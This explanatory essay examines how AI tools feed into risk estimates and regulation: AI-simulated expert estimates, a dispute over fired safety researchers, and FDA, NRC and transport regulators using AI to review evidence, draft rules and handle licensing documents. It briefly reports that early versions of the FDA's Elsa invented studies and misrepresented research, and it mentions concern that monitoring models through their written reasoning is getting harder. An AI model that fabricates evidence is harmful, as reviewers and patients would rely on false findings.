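Quantitative risk models break a harm into steps and give each step a probability. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, used this approach for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Some of its estimates came from human experts and others from language models that simulated experts. A much simpler model than SaferAI's looks like this:

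Serious attacks per year = attempts × chance of getting in × chance of serious damage once in

Suppose there are 200 break-in attempts a year, 10% succeed, and 20% of the successful ones do serious damage. That makes 200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4 serious attacks a year. An analyst can estimate how much a new AI model adds to the danger by comparing this figure with and without the model.

Language models are useful here because a detailed risk model can require hundreds of estimates, more than a panel of experts has time to make. Language models can also redo all the estimates whenever a new test result arrives.

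One model may err in the same direction on all three figures. If it underestimates each by a third, the answer is 4 × (2/3)³, or about 1.2 serious attacks a year instead of 4. Errors by three unrelated experts would be more likely to partly cancel out. Asking the same model a hundred times would narrow the spread of its answers but not remove the shared error, so the estimate could look more certain than it is.

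The forecasting result is also weaker support than it first appears. Its questions had answers within months, so Wilson could score every forecast, but nobody can score an estimate of how likely a new model is to help cause a catastrophe that has never happened. Human experts are not an ideal alternative, since Strigini's doubts about the probabilities they give for near-perfect software apply here too. A model that forecasts its own abilities, or its successor's, also lacks independence in the same way as a related grader.

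Developers could sensibly let AI make the first estimates, then identify the few that most affect the result and have experts estimate those themselves before seeing the AI's figures. The person who signs could then explain the numbers that matter. If the AI's estimate of 1.2 attacks a year would allow a release and the experts' estimate of 4 would not, somebody has to defend the choice between them.

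### Can staff object?

An expert who thinks that a risk estimate is too low needs to be able to say so, especially when the evidence is secret. In its policy, Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one board member must receive any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These channels are mainly for breaches of the policy, so a scientist who disagrees with a judgement may have no breach to report. She can criticise the draft, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can overrule her.

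After a dispute about outside communication, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

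The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A month earlier, Transformer had also quoted Korbak as "deeply worried" that it was becoming harder to monitor models through their written reasoning. That does not show why OpenAI dismissed him. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models needs rules about confidential information, and staff can break those rules while raising a legitimate concern. The public can't tell whether that happened here without the messages and the findings of the investigation.

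The effect on colleagues depends only partly on who was right. A researcher who sees three people lose their jobs after such a dispute may keep a doubt to herself if she isn't sure what she is allowed to tell an evaluator. Written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would help them judge this before they risk speaking up.

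## How do regulators use AI tools and still answer for their decisions?

A developer's own staff are not the only people who can question its risk estimates. Regulators can too, but they have begun to use AI themselves, so an official who questions a company may be relying on a tool just as the company's experts did. Officials use these tools to choose what to inspect, to review the evidence that companies submit, and to draft decisions or rules. Each use leaves them with something different to explain:

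| Use of AI | What the official must still be able to explain |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | Why a site got a short visit or none, and how the agency would find out if that was a mistake |
| Reviewing evidence | What she read herself, and why it supports her finding |
| Drafting a decision or rule | Why the agency chose this option over the alternatives, and which evidence supports each step |

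### Choosing what to inspect

Agencies can't inspect everything. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2024 nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42% of those registered with the FDA, were overdue for a safety check. The FDA is now trying one-day inspections at low-risk sites, and its commissioner has said that AI helps identify those sites, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. It also reports that other officials said AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out in future.

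A low-risk label may not count as a regulatory decision, but it can determine what inspectors find. Suppose AI labels 600 factories as low risk, and 12 of them have a dangerous fault. If these factories get a one-day visit that finds 40% of such faults, instead of a full inspection that finds 80%, inspectors will find about five faults instead of ten. The low number will look like evidence that the labels were right. The agency could check the labels by fully inspecting a random 100 of these factories, but on average only about two would have a dangerous fault, so it might need several years of results to learn much.

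Hardly anyone will demand an explanation in the meantime. A company that gets an extra inspection may ask why, but one that gets a short visit has no reason to complain, and its patients don't know the visit was short.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses AI for a similar choice within a single application. When a plant asks to raise its power output, reviewers may have to cover about 120 technical areas. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, shows a prompt that asks the agency's tool, SimplifAI, to sort an application's sections into three bins for a graded review, in which some sections get more scrutiny than others. The tool must also state which of the NRC's written criteria it applied to each section. A reviewer can dispute a stated criterion more easily than a bare risk score, much as the toxicologist could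 dispute a written rule, but she still has to open the section to check whether the criterion fits.

### Reviewing the evidence

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Within a few days, the agency's commissioner said a scientific reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes (Regulatory Focus, 2025). By December, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily, according to the FDA. Some reviewers were less impressed. Athni (2026) writes in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that early versions invented studies or misrepresented research.

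The FDA responds to such worries by saying that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. That is hard to reconcile with the six-minute task. Nobody can check days' worth of reading in six minutes, so the reviewer either spent more time on it afterwards or relied on Elsa for much of it.

Verification became harder in May 2026, when the FDA connected Elsa 4.0 to a new platform that combines more than 40 data sources. Staff used to gather documents and give them to Elsa, but now they can ask a question and Elsa finds the documents. In Athni's example, a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant could search earlier applications, clinical evidence and injury reports at once. This may well turn up a warning that she would have missed in a separate database. But if Elsa fails to retrieve an important injury report, the reviewer can verify every document on her screen and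 still not know that one is missing.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has been more tentative. It authorises new trains and infrastructure once they meet common technical standards. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), ORR promises to "explore and report on" AI in this process by the end of March 2027, but it has not committed to using AI for authorisations. It will look at how companies might use AI to produce evidence of compliance, how the bodies that assess this evidence might use it to work faster, and how ORR itself might use it to assess applications. Covering all three stages is useful because an error could pass from one tool to the next.

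ORR has an internal tool that finds evidence its asset management team has overlooked and shows its working so that staff can check the sources. This use is fairly safe because the tool adds to the team's own discussion.

The NRC's tool can compare an application with earlier ones and with reviewers' past questions. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that the agency's chief data officer credits AI with shorter reviews. Past questions should help most with familiar plants. They are less useful for a new type of reactor, where the important question may be one nobody has asked before. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* (2026) states that AI is not a substitute for professional judgement, but a reviewer who starts from a list of old questions will need time to think of new ones.

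### Drafting safety rules in 20 minutes

In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on meeting notes and interviews with six staff members. The department did not comment.

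The main reason for the plan was speed, since a rule can take months or years to write. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the notes, he said, "We don't even need a very good rule", and that "good enough" would do. The presenter at the demonstration reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that much of the explanatory text in such documents was "word salad" anyway.

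Staff objected that the work requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and earlier court cases, and that mistakes could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Gemini has improved since then, so that comparison may be out of date. A more lasting problem is that the sample document Gemini produced for the demonstration seemed, as one employee recalled, to lack the actual text of the regulation, which is the part people would have to obey.

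AI can still help regulators write rules. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it would make sense to try these tools with a lot of scepticism. An expert who has already decided what a rule should require might reasonably let Gemini draft the background section. According to one employee, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

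### The duty to give reasons

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and explain the final version. Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the Supreme Court's main grounds for finding a rule arbitrary or capricious: the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

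In the leading case, the same department's road safety agency withdrew a rule in 1981 that would have required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that most manufacturers would choose the belts and that many people would detach them. In 1983 the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An AI draft could easily leave out an option in the same way, and proofreading would not reveal the omission.

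Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. It is therefore risky for an official to adopt reasoning she can't reconstruct. If someone challenges a figure in the rule, she won't know where it came from, or whether the agency rejected an alternative or never considered it. If the agency used a model to inform the rule, it must be able to defend the model with a full analysis. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials expect some AI-assisted rules to be at risk in court.

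This protection has a limit. Since a 1941 Supreme Court ruling, courts have generally reviewed the record rather than question officials about how they reached a decision, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. So if an AI system writes a careful explanation that the evidence supports, the rule may survive even if no official thought it through. Ascher, a lawyer at an advocacy group, argues that to meet its duties an agency must independently confirm a model's reasoning rather than rubber-stamp its output, but he acknowledges that this argument is untested.

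The duty to give reasons is therefore more useful for exposing bad reasoning than for proving that a person did the reasoning. It also applies unevenly to the three uses. Courts examine rules closely but rarely review an agency's choice of which factory to inspect.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Regulators of AI depend heavily on what developers tell them. Three sets of rules now cover the risk assessments that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign off internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are state laws for the largest developers.

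| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Developers assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of serious risks to specific parts of the organisation, including senior management | Developers describe their internal governance but need not name an accountable person | Largely follows California |
| Risk reports | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release | A public report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
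| Outside evaluation | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions, for example if no qualified evaluator is available | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part but need not hire any | Largely follows California |
| Dates | Published July 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

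The EU code does the most to make particular people answer for a risk and to have outsiders test the model. The state laws rely more on publicity. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who relied on an AI-written analysis might use that defence, and a court would then have to decide how much checking was reasonable.

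Britain has no comparable law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power. Developers work with it voluntarily. British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. The institute's experts could find a serious danger in a model and be unable to do more than warn people.

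The committee wants a single AI regulator with the power to impose sanctions, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. It also says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. That standard would also be a good test for the new regulator's own staff when they use AI tools.

### When AI writes the evidence and AI reads it

Nuclear licensing is the field closest to having both applicants and regulators use AI. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that it uses AI to check its designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). In a test that the Department of Energy (2026) described, an AI tool called Gordian took one day to turn a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of NRC licensing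 material, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the document and judged it rigorous. A planned "reviewing agent" will compare such documents with NRC guidance before they are submitted.

Dave and colleagues, who work at two national laboratories, propose connecting the two sides directly. The applicant's AI agents and the regulator's would exchange questions and answers through a shared log that nobody can secretly alter:

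1. The regulator's agent asks for technical information, and the applicant's agent answers from the company's private files.
2. Each binding statement that an agent writes must cite a source. If it can't, a person has to write the statement.
3. Routine exchanges finish without human approval, though officials can watch and intervene at any time.
4. A named person must sign anything legally binding, such as a formal question to the applicant or the final safety evaluation.

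The log would give courts and the public a more complete record than most human reviews do. But an official with a long queue could sign off on a proposed action after reading only the summary the agent sends her, and the log would still contain her valid signature. The citation rule doesn't solve this, because a real source may not support the claim it is cited for.

Dave and colleagues expect many licensing documents to be routine because 95% of the 1,236 they studied had no "blocking issue", such as a wait for NRC guidance. They used a language model to classify the documents, and even if it made no mistakes, a document with no blocking issue can still contain a wrong calculation.

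The paper projects that costs would fall by 50–77% from a baseline of $89 million, and that the time would fall from 42 months to 15. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares the same 15 months with an earlier application by the company NuScale, which took seven years and cost $500 million. This comparison makes the gain look much larger.

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object to AI-written licensing documents altogether. They argue that the documents are only a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks. When engineers work out why a plant is safe and then write it down, the document is evidence of their understanding. A regulator can no longer assume that anyone at the company has that understanding if AI wrote the document. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite low accuracy scores for language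 models, but these come from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Their argument about understanding would hold even if the AI made no mistakes.

A regulator's AI review of a document may add less protection than a second reader should. If the regulator's tool shares a base model with the applicant's, it may miss the same errors, as can happen when a developer uses a related model as a grader. A shared base model is plausible because agencies and companies buy from the same few suppliers. The FDA and the Department of Transportation both use Gemini, and the NRC has been testing Gemini and ChatGPT. Regulators could ask applicants which model they used and choose a different one, but the two models could still miss some of the same errors.

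The best remaining human checks, such as a separate calculation, don't start from the applicant's text. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory spent four years building reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, and a mistake in the company's text can't change their results. Harter also uses AI every day, and told Cowboy State Daily that it gets him 70–90% of the way but that the expert has to examine the output and is ultimately responsible. Regulators can also question the company's engineers in person, without their tools, about why a particular accident can't happen. They could then judge from the answers whether the engineers understand the risk, which Guerra and Khlaaf fear the document no longer shows.

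### Who is left to check?

Both checks need experienced staff, and the agencies adopting AI have been losing them. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most senior people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some a month later.

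The staff shortage is a legitimate reason to use AI. A presidential order limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months, whatever the NRC's staffing. Without AI, a smaller team would probably have to read the same application in a hurry, and tired people overlook things too. SimplifAI may also preserve some of what retiring reviewers knew, since it can find the questions they asked.

But the same shortage weakens the human check that makes AI acceptable. A new reviewer can confirm that a citation exists but is less likely to notice that a 208-page document leaves out an accident that a colleague with 30 years' experience would have asked about.

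The shortage is also partly the NRC's choice. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a workforce review.

In FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency's chief AI officer says that success would mean less administrative work for inspectors and faster access to information for reviewers, without any loss of quality or independence. These are sensible uses of AI, provided that reviewers can spend the time saved on the evidence. If managers instead shorten the deadline or cut more posts, the official who signs the decision will have no extra time to check the tool.
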